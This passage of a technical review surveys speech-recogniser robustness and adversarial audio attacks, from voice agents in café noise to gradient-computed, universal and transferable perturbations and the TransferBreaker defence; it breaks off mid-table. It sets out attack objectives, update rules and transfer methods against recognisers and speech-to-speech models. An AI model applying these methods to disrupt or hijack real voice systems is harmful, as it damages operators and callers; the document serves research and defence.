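In clean audio, the cascades completed an average of 51% of tasks across all 213 scenarios and the speech-to-speech models 52%, so a higher starting score does not explain the cascades' larger drop. The two remaining agents belong to neither group because they take in audio but use a separate program to speak.

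### Cascades against speech-to-speech models

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* found the opposite, with cascades losing less accuracy in babble than speech models did. Its noise was much stronger, down to 0 decibels, so noise level can't explain why cascades degraded more in the café, though other differences between the two studies can.

The difference in tasks is probably the most important. The earlier study's sentiment questions could often be answered from a poor transcript, but one wrong character makes a confirmation code useless. Across Bogavelli and colleagues' seven cascades, accuracy on names, codes and dates correlated strongly with task completion (0.93, in clean audio). Seven systems is a small sample, and a cascade with a good recogniser may also have a good language model. Still, recognition errors that have little effect on a sentiment test would plausibly lower scores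 on a test that requires exact details.

In the earlier study, each system received a complete recording. In a live call, the system must also detect when the customer starts and finishes speaking, and many of the cascades did this badly even before noise was added. Five of the seven sometimes permanently stopped responding after the caller said something short, such as "Yes, that's correct". The cascade of Deepgram's Nova-3 and GPT-5.4 failed to finish 36% of its clean conversations, mostly for this reason. A speech detector that misses a short "yes" in quiet is likely to miss more of them in a café. These failures are evidence against the way these particular systems manage turns, not against transcribing speech first and reasoning about the text afterwards. Bogavelli and colleagues left every system on its default settings.

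The models also differed. The earlier study's speech models included the old Gemini 2.0 Flash, and only one of the seven newer cascades used Whisper large-v3.

In VAmoS Energy, the six speech-to-speech models completed 37% of calls on average, against 23% for the eight cascades. These averages cover all four backgrounds, so they do not show which type of agent lost more in noise. Several of the cascades also used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly old language model, which would hold them back in silence as well. With television in the background, nine agents completed less than 5% of calls, and since only eight agents were cascades, at least one of the nine was a speech-to-speech model. Two other speech-to-speech models, Grok Voice and GPT-Live, coped best with television.

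The better evidence currently favours speech-to-speech models for calls that depend on exact details and take place in moderate café noise. That evidence covers three models from two companies and one kind of noise, and results vary widely within each group. Bogavelli and colleagues found that noise and accents significantly worsened between 11% and 87% of measurements, depending on the cascade.

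Two agents in VAmoS Energy show that a cascade's performance can depend heavily on parts other than its models. LiveKit and Pipecat are both frameworks for connecting models into an agent, and Meyer and colleagues gave them the same recogniser, language model and synthetic voice. LiveKit completed 29.4% of its calls and Pipecat 17.3%, the lowest rate of all the agents. Two months earlier, Pipecat had come first in *VAmoS Bench* with 71.0%, on calls that were clean and simpler.

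## Noise computed with full access to the model

An attacker who has a speech recogniser's weights can design noise to make it fail. Software calculates how each audio sample affects the transcript, then combines thousands of tiny changes into one faint signal. In white-box tests, such signals have caused large errors at levels where random noise has almost no effect.

### The two objectives

An untargeted attack starts with a recording $x$ and its correct transcript $y$. It searches for the added noise $\delta$ that makes the model consider the correct transcript as improbable as possible:

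$$\max_{\delta}\ L(x+\delta,\ y)\qquad\text{such that}\qquad \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

Here $L$ is the loss, the number that developers try to lower when they train the model. For a CTC model, it is $-\log P(y\mid x+\delta)$, which is close to zero when the model is sure of the correct text and grows as that text becomes less probable. The limit $\varepsilon$ controls loudness. Shah and colleagues calculate it from a chosen signal-to-noise ratio:

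$$\varepsilon = 10^{-\mathrm{SNR}/20}\,\|x\|_2$$

A targeted attack uses a text $t$ that the attacker has chosen, and lowers the loss on it instead of raising the loss on the correct text:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, L(x+\delta,\ t)$$

The first term penalizes loudness, and the second penalizes any transcript other than $t$. The constant $c$ sets the balance between them. If $c$ is too small, the optimal solution adds almost no noise and leaves the transcript unchanged. If $c$ is large, the search allows louder noise if that produces the chosen words. Carlini and Wagner, who used this objective in 2018, also capped the noise's peak level.

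Both objectives use the loss instead of the word error rate because a search needs a measure that responds to small changes in the waveform. A tiny change usually alters no words, so the error rate stays flat and then jumps. The loss changes smoothly, but an attack can raise it a lot without causing many wrong words.

### Gradient steps and projection

The recording of "turn off the light" is stored as 32,000 numbers. Software that has the model's weights can work backwards through the network and calculate a slope for each number: how much the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. Together, these slopes are called the gradient. An untargeted attack moves every number a little in the direction that raises the loss, and a targeted attack moves every number in the direction that lowers it. Training uses the same calculation but adjusts the weights instead of the audio.

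After a few steps, the noise may be louder than the limit allows. Projection brings it back to the nearest signal within the limit. For a limit on the $L_2$ norm, this means turning the whole noise down by one factor. For a limit on the largest sample, it means clipping each sample that has gone too far. One round of the untargeted attack is then

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(\delta+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\delta L}{\|\nabla_\delta L\|_2}\right)$$

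where $\nabla_\delta L$ is the gradient, $\alpha$ is the size of the step and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection. The slopes are only accurate close to the current waveform, so software recalculates them after every step and repeats the process many times.

### Why faint noise can be enough

For very small noise, the change in the loss is roughly the sum of each slope $g_i$ multiplied by the change to that sample:

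$$L(x+\delta,\ y)-L(x,\ y)\ \approx\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,\delta_i$$

Computed noise gives every term the same sign, so thousands of individually negligible effects add up to $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. With random noise, about half the terms are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel, typically leaving about $\varepsilon\|g\|_2/\sqrt{N}$. For 32,000 samples, $\sqrt{N}$ is about 179, so by this estimate random noise would have to be 45 decibels stronger to change the loss as much.

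The estimate is crude because it holds only for small changes and ignores how noise covers speech, which is how loud everyday noise does most of its damage. But experiments support its direction. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, added three seconds of white noise to audiobook recordings at 20 decibels. The error rate of a wav2vec 2.0 model stayed within 0.2 percentage points of its usual 2%. Noise computed with repeated gradient steps, at the same level and over the same three seconds, raised it to between 12% and 17%.

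Training on many noisy recordings probably widens the difference between ordinary and adversarial noise, because those recordings include fans and traffic but almost never contain a pattern that matches the model's gradients.

### From chosen sentences to universal signals

The early attacks targeted recognisers that few people would choose today. Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, a CTC model, by trying to make it transcribe each of 100 recordings as ten different wrong sentences. They counted an attack as successful only if the transcript matched the chosen sentence exactly, and all of their attacks succeeded. Longer sentences needed louder noise, at about 0.1 decibels per extra character. The same method made DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as sentences and return nothing for real speech. Each attack took about an hour to compute on a single graphics card, so the method could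 not be used on live speech.

Computing the noise with the ordinary training loss made it louder than necessary. Suppose the target is "ABCD" and the model already outputs "ABCX". Only the last letter needs to change, but the ordinary loss also rewards making the A more like an A. A loss that ignores letters that already match the target reduced the average noise from −31 to −38 decibels on the paper's peak measure. The quieter noise was reliable only against the simplest decoding method, which takes the most likely label in each frame.

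Researchers were still attacking DeepSpeech in 2025. In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*, Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) tried to make it transcribe recordings of 109 speakers as 16 chosen phrases. They report results for all 109 speakers with the target "yes" but for only 47 with one 17-word sentence, presumably because the attack failed on the others. The noise could also confuse software that identifies speakers. One such program matched every altered recording to its speaker when the target was "yes", but only 44% when it was a long sentence.

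Instead of adding noise directly to the waveform, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Attack to Automatic Speech Recognition*, converted speech into the internal representation of a voice-conversion program, changed that representation and converted it back. The word error rate rose by an average of 101 percentage points over clean speech, 25 points more than with Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the rate of exact success was 11 points higher. Carlini and Wagner's attack therefore succeeded at most 89% of the time on average in these tests, so its 100% success rate in 2018 did not hold for every model and setting.

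#### Hiding noise under the speech

In separate 2019 papers, Schönherr et al. and Qin et al. replaced the single limit on loudness with the ear's masking threshold, the level below which the speech should hide the noise. A loud vowel hides more noise than a pause does, so this can allow more total noise energy than a uniform limit.

*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, by Qin and colleagues, reports that most evaluators could still hear the noise designed to withstand room acoustics. An attacker has to use stronger noise when the audio is played aloud, and not all of it can be kept below the masking threshold.

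#### One signal for many recordings

All of these attacks compute new noise for each recording. Neekhara and colleagues showed in 2019 that a single signal could disrupt many recordings in DeepSpeech. They built it up by going through a set of recordings and adding the small change that each one still needed. Xie and colleagues use a more direct version, which raises the average loss over a set $D$ of recordings and their transcripts:

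$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} L(x+\delta,\ y)$$

The attacker computes a universal perturbation once, in advance, and then adds it to speech that was not in the set used to compute it. The perturbation has to work without information about the words, voice or timing of that speech, so it is usually weaker than noise made for one recording.

Soon after Whisper's release in 2022, Olivier and Raj found that its robustness to ordinary noise did not extend to computed noise. *Muting Whisper* (2024) used a universal signal to make the model return an empty transcript. Whisper's decoder writes a special marker when it has finished a transcript. The attack puts a short sound entirely before the speech, optimised to make that marker the decoder's first output. A voice agent can easily detect an empty transcript.

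### Natural and computed noise on the same models

A recogniser that copes well with fans and traffic might also be expected to cope well with computed noise. Speech Robust Bench, Shah and colleagues' 2024 benchmark, tested both on one set of models. Its 114 scenarios include environmental noise, echo, accents, meetings, dinner parties, synthetic voices, and effects such as changed speed or pitch. For computed noise, the benchmark uses a separate perturbation for each recording and a universal one, both at signal-to-noise ratios from 10 to 40 decibels. These are averages for some of the English models:

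| Model | Environmental noise (normalised score) | Universal noise (points of word error rate) | Noise made for each recording (points of word error rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 53.6 |
| Whisper base | 8.7 | 2.7 | 88.5 |
| Canary 1B | 4.4 | 14.8 | 61.7 |
| Parakeet 1.1B, transducer | 4.2 | 10.9 | 69.1 |
| Parakeet 1.1B, CTC | 4.2 | 8.4 | 71.2 |
| HuBERT XL | 15.5 | 13.9 | 36.8 |
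| wav2vec 2.0 large | 19.0 | 16.6 | 31.1 |

Lower is better in every column. Only the environmental scores are normalised, so comparisons are useful only between models in the same column. Whisper large did much better than wav2vec 2.0 large in environmental noise, but lost 22.5 points more than wav2vec 2.0 large with noise made for each recording.

#### Does the order really reverse?

The benchmark's detailed results make the reversal look less general. The averages combine two collections, audiobook readings and TED talks:

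| Noise made for each recording | Audiobooks | TED talks |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 43.6 points | 63.6 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 44.3 points | 17.9 points |

On audiobooks, the two models were level. HuBERT XL and four other models from the wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT families did worse there than Whisper large, with losses of 50 to 61 points. The older models' advantage comes entirely from the TED talks. Shah and colleagues point out the difference between the collections but do not explain it.

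They conclude that CTC models are sturdier under attack than encoder-decoder models, but the results for the two Parakeet models are hard to reconcile with that. These models belong to one family and are the same size but use different decoders, and the CTC version lost slightly more accuracy than the transducer. Both lost more than Whisper large, which is an encoder-decoder model.

An encoder-decoder model's reliance on its own earlier text could still make some failures worse, since one wrong word can lead to another or to a loop of repeated phrases. Errors have less opportunity to spread this way in a CTC model. On TED talks, the smallest Whisper model's error rate rose by 110.9 points, from 14.4% to about 125%, which is possible only if the model inserted many words that nobody spoke. These insertions are consistent with the explanation, but they do not show why Whisper large did worse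 than wav2vec on one collection and not on the other.

The scores on environmental noise have a simpler explanation. Whisper's training data included a wide range of recording conditions, which would help with similar sounds but not necessarily with computed noise. Shah and colleagues found that models with fewer errors on clean speech also tended to be more robust to both kinds of noise, but the relationship was much weaker for computed noise.

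#### Size, language and universal noise

Larger models were generally more robust to noise made for each recording. On TED talks, the loss fell from 110.9 points for Whisper tiny to 69.8 for small and 63.6 for large. With universal noise on the same talks, the loss instead rose with model size, from 1.3 points for tiny to 2.2 for small and 9.0 for large. Shah and colleagues suggest that universal signals generalise less well on small Whisper models. This pattern did not hold on audiobooks, where universal noise led to a loss of 22.5 points for Whisper tiny and 3.4 for Whisper large.

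Every model in the first table lost less to universal noise than to noise made for each recording, usually by a wide margin. Some models outside the table were much more vulnerable to universal noise. SpeechT5, an older encoder-decoder model, lost 52.4 points to it on audiobooks.

The attacks were more damaging in Spanish. Noise made for each recording raised the error rate by 65.0 points for Whisper large and 159.5 for Whisper base. On English audiobooks, computed noise also raised Whisper large's error rate more for women than for men. Shah and colleagues found this surprising because the attack does not target a specific frequency range.

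### Preparing noise for words not yet spoken

Noise made for one recording is the most harmful kind, but the usual method needs the whole recording in advance. In a live conversation, the attacker has heard only the beginning of the sentence. Once the noise starts, the microphone picks up both the noise and the speech, so the attacker can no longer record the speech cleanly.

Xie and colleagues built a system that transcribes the first one to four seconds of speech and uses Llama 3 8B to predict the next words. A neural network, the generator, then uses the audio, the transcript and the prediction to produce three seconds of noise. The researchers trained the generator in advance to raise the loss of the recogniser under attack, so it needs no gradient steps while the person is talking.

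The researchers tested the system on audiobook recordings with a wav2vec 2.0 model that had a word error rate of about 2% on clean speech. The noise was at 20 decibels. In the best case, after listening for one second, the system raised the error rate to 35.6%. A version of the generator that received only the sound reached 15.2%. Their version of a 2022 attack on live speech reached 12.2%.

The best case assumes that computing the noise takes no time. On a data-centre graphics card, the whole process took an average of 0.66 seconds, almost all of it spent on the language model's prediction. That is fast for three seconds of noise but too slow for the no-delay condition. Averaging over the four listening times gives a more useful comparison:

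| Attack | No delay | 0.5 seconds | 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and predicted words | 27.9% | 19.2% | 17.0% |
| Sound only | 15.6% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
| One universal signal | 13.8% | 13.9% | 12.2% |
| Gradient steps using the whole recording | 14.2% | 13.6% | 12.8% |

Only the one-second delay gives the language model enough time to run. At that delay, the predicted words add about 3 points, compared with 12 points with no delay. Even 3 points may overstate the benefit, because the version without predicted words doesn't have to wait for a language model and could start almost at once. Its fairest score is therefore 15.6%, against 17.0% for the full system. A faster language model would restore some of the advantage.

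Small differences in this table are also uncertain. The researchers trained a separate generator for each combination of listening time and delay, and the results vary erratically. With a one-second delay, the full system reached 18.9% after two seconds of listening, 11.3% after three and 18.7% after four.

#### Does the prediction matter?

If the system works because it predicts what the speaker will say, it should work at least as well when given the actual words. Xie and colleagues tested this by replacing the language model's prediction with the recogniser's own transcript of the next three seconds. With no delay, the average error rate was 17.9%, ten percentage points lower than with the prediction, so the noise disrupted recognition less.

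They conclude that the attack benefits from text input but does not need the prediction to be correct. That weakens the idea in the paper's title. The generator may be using the transcript of the audio received so far, or the extra text may have helped its training. Replacing the prediction with random words would help distinguish these explanations.

#### Short requests

Three seconds of noise covers most of a short request but only part of a long sentence. In the best case for the attack, the median error rate was above 93% for recordings with 6 to 15 words and 27% for longer ones. Voice assistant commands are usually short, so the overall figure of 35.6% probably understates the attack's effect on them.

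Recording quality also mattered. The researchers ran the same attack, again with no delay, on short clips volunteers recorded with their own microphones. Without the noise, the recogniser had a word error rate of 26% on these clips. The noise raised the error rate of the median clip by 183 percentage points, compared with 33 for audiobooks. An increase that large means the recogniser inserted many extra words.

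In all of these tests, software added the noise directly to the audio file. Xie and colleagues leave tests with loudspeakers and defended systems to future work.

### Reading a white-box result

A white-box test heavily favors the attacker, who has the model's weights, adds the noise exactly as computed, and often has the finished recording and its correct transcript. The attacker then searches for the most damaging noise within the limit. The resulting error rate describes a bad case for one known model. It does not estimate how often users will meet that case, which everyday noise is very unlikely to produce. Dar and colleagues make a similar point about their own attack, which they had not tried through loudspeakers or without access to the weights.

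Whisper's weights are public, so obtaining them is much easier than adding noise exactly to a stranger's live speech.

White-box tests can also miss the worst case. Xie and colleagues computed noise with gradient steps on the whole recording as a reference point for what an attacker with complete information could do. Their generator received only the beginning of the recording, yet with no delay it caused about twice as many errors as the gradient steps did. Both methods had the same loudness limit, so the gradient search could in principle have found noise at least as harmful. The search may have stopped too early, or it may have raised the loss without changing many words.

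The same doubt applies to the low scores in Speech Robust Bench. On TED talks, wav2vec 2.0 lost only 17.9 points, which may mean that the model was robust there or that the search for harmful noise got stuck. A large loss is more conclusive because it proves that such noise exists. Stronger evidence of robustness would come from several different attacks that all fail.

### Newer speech-to-speech models

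The recognisers in Speech Robust Bench and *Hearing the Unspoken* date from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates may not apply to current products. More recently, Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a different kind of failure in *Never Stop Speaking*, computing noise that keeps speech-to-speech models from finishing their answers.

These models generate an answer piece by piece and stop when they produce an end marker. The attack lowers the probability of that marker throughout the answer. It also keeps the model's internal representation of the request close to the original, so that the model still understands the question. Cheng and colleagues tested two recent open models with a limit of 1,024 pieces per answer:

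| Model | Average length, clean audio | Average length, computed noise | Answers that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-Audio-1.5B | 198 | 942 | 87% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat-8B | 214 | 920 | 84% |

Random noise never made an answer reach the limit. The computed noise was extremely faint. It changed no sample by more than 0.0001, assuming the samples run from −1 to 1, as is usual. For speech that peaks at 0.5, a change of that size is −74 decibels on Carlini and Wagner's peak measure, far below the −31 decibels of their first attack.

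Much of the extra output is silence, but generating it ties up the operator's computers and could leave a caller waiting. This attack is the reverse of the one in *Muting Whisper*, which makes the model produce its end marker immediately. Cheng and colleagues designed the noise to preserve the meaning of the request, so their success rates do not measure how easily computed noise could make the same models mishear it.

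## Tests of transfer to other models

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes Whisper, meaning it continues training the finished model on recordings of its own doctors, and keeps the new weights private. An attacker can't calculate gradients on the hospital's model, but can download the original Whisper and calculate them there. A transfer test measures how much such an attacker could achieve. Researchers compute noise on a surrogate model they can inspect, save the altered recording, and give the same file to a target model that wasn't used to compute the noise.

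Whether an attack transfers depends on how the surrogate and target models are related. They may share a design and differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training, or they may have different architectures and training data. The target may also be a fine-tuned copy of the surrogate, like the hospital's model, or a commercial service whose design is secret. Universal perturbations transfer in another sense, from one utterance to the next, but this does not show that they work on another model.

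### What two models need to share

Noise computed on a surrogate follows the surrogate's gradient. For very small noise with an $L_2$ limit of $\varepsilon$, the loss of the target model changes by about

$$L_t(x+\delta,\ y)-L_t(x,\ y)\ \approx\ \varepsilon\,\|g_t\|_2\,\cos\theta$$

where $g_t$ is the target's gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients of the two models. If the gradients point the same way, the cosine is 1 and the noise works as well as a white-box attack. For the two-second recording of 32,000 samples, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 1/179, and the noise then does no more than random noise.

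With a cosine of 0.1, the noise would have only a tenth of its white-box effect, but about 18 times the effect of random noise. An untargeted attack can therefore transfer between quite different models. A targeted attack needs the models to be more alike, because the noise has to push the target model towards every letter of one particular text.

### Separately trained copies

Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) reported the most discouraging early result for attackers in *SoK*, a review of attacks on speech and speaker recognition. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on the same audiobook recordings, changing only the random seed. They took 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and computed noise on one copy to make it output 11 chosen phrases, such as "open the door". They counted a transfer only if another copy returned exactly the chosen phrase.

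None of the 17,243 altered files transferred to the other copies of the model, and the chosen phrase never appeared among those copies' ten most probable transcripts. Training with the same seed made no difference, which Abdullah and colleagues attribute to small, unpredictable variations in how graphics cards calculate.

The number of files overstates the evidence because the attack often saved several files for the same recording and phrase, so there were at most 1,078 distinct combinations. But a second attack method, run on the same recordings with nine phrases, also produced no transfers.

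The exception was a target text very close to the original. For "Mary had a little lamb", the second most likely transcript might be "Mary belittled a lamb". The team used such near misses as targets:

| Chosen text | Transferred, fainter noise | Transferred, stronger noise |
|---|---|---|
| Second most likely transcript | 6.5% | 40% |
| Third most likely transcript | 3.0% | 31% |
| Unrelated phrase | 0% | 0% |

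Ordinary noise might also make a recogniser output its second-ranked transcript, so part of the 40% may not be specific to computed noise. Still, an untargeted attacker needs only a wrong transcript, such as "Mary belittled a lamb". The experiment counted a file as a failure unless it produced the exact phrase, even if the other copy returned gibberish. The review's conclusion that attacks "almost universally fail to transfer" is therefore well supported only for chosen phrases unrelated to the speech.

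### Removing sound instead of optimising noise

A year earlier, several of the same researchers had achieved transfer with a different method. In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019) split speech into components, such as its separate frequencies, and removed some of the weakest. They then rebuilt the recording and checked whether the transcript had changed. If necessary, they adjusted how much to remove and tried again, needing fewer than 15 attempts. The title comes from a recording of "no evil" that a recogniser transcribed as "Kenansville", a town in Florida.

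The attack assumes that recognisers rely on parts of the speech signal that people hardly need. Online listeners rated the altered recordings about the same as the originals, with no statistically significant difference. Vowels were more vulnerable than other sounds, and the attack still worked after the audio passed through a mobile phone network.

This attack uses no gradients. It exploits the steps that prepare audio for the model. Those steps were similar across the systems of the time, which helps explain why the attack transferred better than noise fitted to one model's weights. The 100% error rate is the highest reported, and the attacker can't choose the resulting text. The results date from 2019, and shared preparation steps are a weaker reason to expect transfer to some later recognisers, such as wav2vec 2.0, which learn their own features from the raw waveform.

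### A dispute over commercial services

In *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reject the other review's pessimism. They report that targeted attacks using noise computed with gradients transferred from DeepSpeech to commercial black-box services, including Microsoft's. They think the earlier attacks failed because the altered recordings contained only weak traces of the chosen phrase, not because anything inherent in speech recognition prevented transfer.

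That explanation is plausible, but it changes how we should interpret a success. A recording with stronger traces of a phrase probably sounds more like somebody saying it. At the extreme, the attacker plays the phrase itself, and every recogniser transcribes it. We can therefore learn about computed noise from targeted transfer only if the study also reports how loud the noise was and whether people could hear the phrase.

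Abdullah and colleagues noticed that altered recordings made for Kaldi, an open recogniser, had earlier worked on the commercial Chinese service iFlytek but not on DeepSpeech. They suspected that iFlytek was running a fine-tuned version of Kaldi, and suggested that transfer might work between a public model and its fine-tuned copies. Six years later, Nafez and colleagues tested this at scale.

### Self-supervised models

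DeepSpeech was already an old design when the two reviews appeared. Many newer recognisers start with self-supervised pretraining, in which a model learns to predict hidden parts of unlabelled audio. Developers then fine-tune the model on recordings with transcripts. wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Data2Vec all use versions of this method.

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, found that targeted noise often transferred between such models. They computed noise for 85 short audiobook recordings using two surrogate models at once, wav2vec 2.0 Large and HuBERT Large, and used a third model to decide which version of the noise to keep. The target for each recording was an unrelated sentence of similar length, such as "He had hardly the strength to stammer". They then tested the noisy recordings on 12 other models, at an average signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels.

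They scored a targeted attack as one minus the word error rate against the chosen sentence, with a minimum of zero. For disruption, they used the word error rate against the correct text, capped at 100%.

| Target models | Match with the chosen sentence | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Six pretrained on the same kind of audiobook recordings as the surrogates | 50–81% | 100% |
| Two pretrained partly or wholly on other recordings | 20–22% | 100% |
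| Four without self-supervised pretraining | 6–8% | 63–91% |

The last row contains the more important result for disruption. Olivier and colleagues describe these four models as partly resisting the attack, and the noise did not make them output the chosen sentences. But it raised the error rates of three models from 2–4% to between 63% and 91%, and that of the fourth from 22% to 76%, even though it was computed on other architectures and not designed for disruption.

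Ordinary noise at 30 decibels would probably not do this. In the tests by Xie and colleagues described earlier, white noise 10 decibels stronger barely affected a wav2vec model, though some of these four models may be more sensitive to noise.

### Why some noise transfers

#### How specific the target is

Olivier and colleagues argue that transfer becomes harder as the attacker's goal becomes more specific. They trained five small recognisers with the same design but different random seeds, then computed noise that only had to put the word "But" in front of the correct transcript. The noise worked 96–100% of the time on the model used to compute it and 18% of the time on average on the other four, ranging from 11% to 28% across the 20 pairs of models.

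They contrast the 18% with the zero that Abdullah and colleagues found for whole phrases. The two experiments used different models and attacks, so the contrast alone doesn't isolate the effect of the target's length or difficulty. The near misses in the DeepSpeech experiment are better evidence of that effect, because only the chosen text changed.

An experiment with image classifiers supports the same conclusion. When the noise only had to control a classifier's top answer, it transferred more than 30% of the time. The transfer rate fell towards 10%, the rate expected by chance, as the noise had to control the order of more top answers. White-box success stayed above 95% throughout.

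#### Overfitting to the surrogate

Noise that exploits the peculiarities of one network may not work on others. Olivier and colleagues reduced this problem with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the surrogate at each step so that the noise can't depend on any one part. Without dropout, the attack reached its goal faster on the surrogate but no longer transferred. A very successful white-box attack can therefore be a poor test of transfer, which may partly explain the early failures.

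Dropout was not enough by itself, however. It produced little transfer to models that had not gone through self-supervised pretraining.

#### Shared pretraining

To test the effect of pretraining, the team also trained wav2vec models from scratch. These were less accurate than the pretrained ones, so a direct comparison would have been unfair. To make a fairer one, the team added pretrained models that had been fine-tuned on very little transcribed speech and made about as many errors on clean audio as the models trained from scratch.

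| Target | Error rate on clean audio | Match with the chosen sentence, by character |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned on 10 hours | 11.1% | 43% |
| Trained from scratch on 960 hours | 11.3% | 7–11% |

Both rows use noise computed on the same two large pretrained models. The target models have the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy, so pretraining most likely explains the difference. Two random sentences match at about 15–20% of characters by this measure, so almost nothing transferred to the model trained from scratch.

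The paper's explanation is that transcription needs only some of the information in speech, so separately trained recognisers can learn to rely on different parts of it. Predicting the sound itself requires nearly all of that information, which would lead pretrained models to learn more of the same features. This remains a hypothesis, because the paper did not measure how much the models' features overlapped.

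A 2022 study by Abdullah and others identified three obstacles to transfer: a hand-designed summary of the sound spectrum as input, recurrent networks, and a large set of possible output symbols. wav2vec 2.0 has none of these, which may have made transfer easier, but the models trained from scratch also had none and still resisted targeted noise.

#### Loudness and language models

Louder noise improved the attack only on models to which the noise already transferred. When the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 30 to 22 decibels, the match with the chosen sentence rose from 66% to 86% for Data2Vec Large. For the four models without self-supervised pretraining, the match fell from 6–8% to 1–4%. Apparently, if the noise points in the wrong direction for the target model, making it louder doesn't bring the transcript closer to the chosen sentence.

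Adding a separate language model, which developers use to correct misspellings, made the targeted attack 8 to 17 points more successful. The attacker's chosen sentences were ordinary English, so the language model corrected misspellings in them too.

### Fine-tuned copies of public models

In one wav2vec test, Olivier and colleagues computed noise on a single base-size model and played it to other models. Three that developers had fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights recovered 44–60% of the chosen words, while nine with other starting weights recovered none. This test used only one surrogate and a simpler attack than the main test.

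In 2026, Nafez and colleagues tested whether untargeted noise computed on a public model transfers to a fine-tuned copy of that model. They fine-tuned four public models on about 30 hours of speech each in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The models were Whisper medium, Whisper large-v3-turbo, a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 and MMS, which covers more than 1,000 languages. For each test recording, they computed the noise using only the public original, then gave the noisy file to the fine-tuned copy.

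The computed noise, which stayed within the 27-decibel limit described earlier, raised the copies' word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6% on average. The effect was weakest on Whisper large-v3-turbo in Polish, where the rate rose from 9.6% to 68.4%. Babble at 15 decibels, with about 16 times the power, raised the error rate of the Polish Whisper medium copy only from 9.6% to 12.9%, while computed noise raised it to 86.7%.

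With the noise added, the speech had a PESQ score of 3.0, and Nafez and colleagues describe a faint hiss that may be audible between words.

They also describe the attack as nearly as strong as one with white-box access to the private copy. Their data don't quite establish that, because they ran white-box tests only on copies trained with a defence. The same noise caused an average error rate of about 136% on the public originals, so the attack lost some strength in transfer, though a transcript with a 93% error rate is already useless.

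#### More training does not remove the weakness

The team also fine-tuned two of the models on up to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary speech, in case 30 hours was too little to move a model away from its original. Errors on clean audio fell steadily, but the error rate under attack fell by only 4 to 5 percentage points between 30 and 1,000 hours, to about 82%. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore appears to offer little protection. The training was a single pass through one collection in one language, though, and a company that trained for much longer might end up with a model less like the original.

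Self-supervised pretraining can't explain all of this transfer. OpenAI trained Whisper on audio with transcripts, and the model chooses from more than 50,000 possible pieces of text, which should have made transfer harder according to the 2022 study. Its fine-tuned copies were still vulnerable. The simplest explanation is that a copy starts with the original's weights and keeps most of its sensitivities.

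#### What the failures look like

The copies also made the same kinds of errors as their originals. Whisper models tended to invent text. One transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit followed by "thanks for watching", the same kind of stock phrase that Whisper produces from noise without speech. The CTC models mostly replaced or dropped letters and split words, for example turning the Polish word "zbiory" into "z biory".

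### Training a copy to resist

The usual defence is adversarial training, which at each step computes noise against the current model and trains the model to transcribe the noisy recording correctly. For small noise, this amounts to reducing the size of the model's whole gradient, so that changing the recording in any direction has little effect. Nafez and colleagues argue that this demanding goal is broader than necessary if the attacker can see only the public original.

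Their defence, TransferBreaker, concentrates on the directions that an attacker can find. Part of the training noise comes from the frozen public model, and the rest comes from the gradients of the public model and the copy combined. The training minimises

$$L(f_t(x),\ y)\ +\ \lambda_1\,L(f_t(x+\delta),\ y)\ +\ \frac{\lambda_2}{d}\,\big\|h_t(x+\delta)-h_b(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $f_t(x)$ is the copy's output, $h_t$ and $h_b$ are the values that the encoders of the copy and the public model produce, and $d$ is the number of those values. The first two terms reward correct transcripts of clean and noisy audio. The last term keeps the copy's encoder values for a noisy recording close to the public model's values for the clean one. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the terms.

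| Fine-tuning method | Error rate, clean audio | Error rate, noise from the public model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial training | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

These are averages over the four models and three languages. TransferBreaker lowers accuracy on clean audio by 2.5 points, less than standard adversarial training does. It also makes training much slower. One pass through the data with Whisper medium took 5.2 hours instead of 0.42, but the finished model runs at its usual speed.

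Cleaning the audio before recognition was less effective than TransferBreaker. For the Polish Whisper medium copy, an ordinary noise-removal program reduced the error rate under attack from 86.7% to 64.2%. A program that uses a diffusion model to remove adversarial noise reduced it to 51.8%, but raised the error rate on clean audio from 9.6% to 23.1%. With TransferBreaker, the error rate was 24.2% under attack and 12.0% on clean audio.

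The team also tried attacks designed to transfer. In the Polish and Portuguese tests, the strongest of these raised the defended models' error rates by 1.4 to 3.2 points more than the attack used for these averages. The defence also remained effective at signal-to-noise ratios from 17 to 37 decibels in a Polish test of two models.

#### An attacker who knows the defence

The 27.8% assumes that the attacker computes noise on the public model and goes no further. An attacker who has read the paper can apply the same defence to another copy and use that copy as the surrogate. Nafez and colleagues tested this, along with attackers who knew even more:

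| Where the attacker computed the noise | Whisper medium, Polish | wav2vec 2.0, Polish | Whisper medium, Portuguese | wav2vec 2.0, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.0% | 16.8% | 15.1% | 23.9% |
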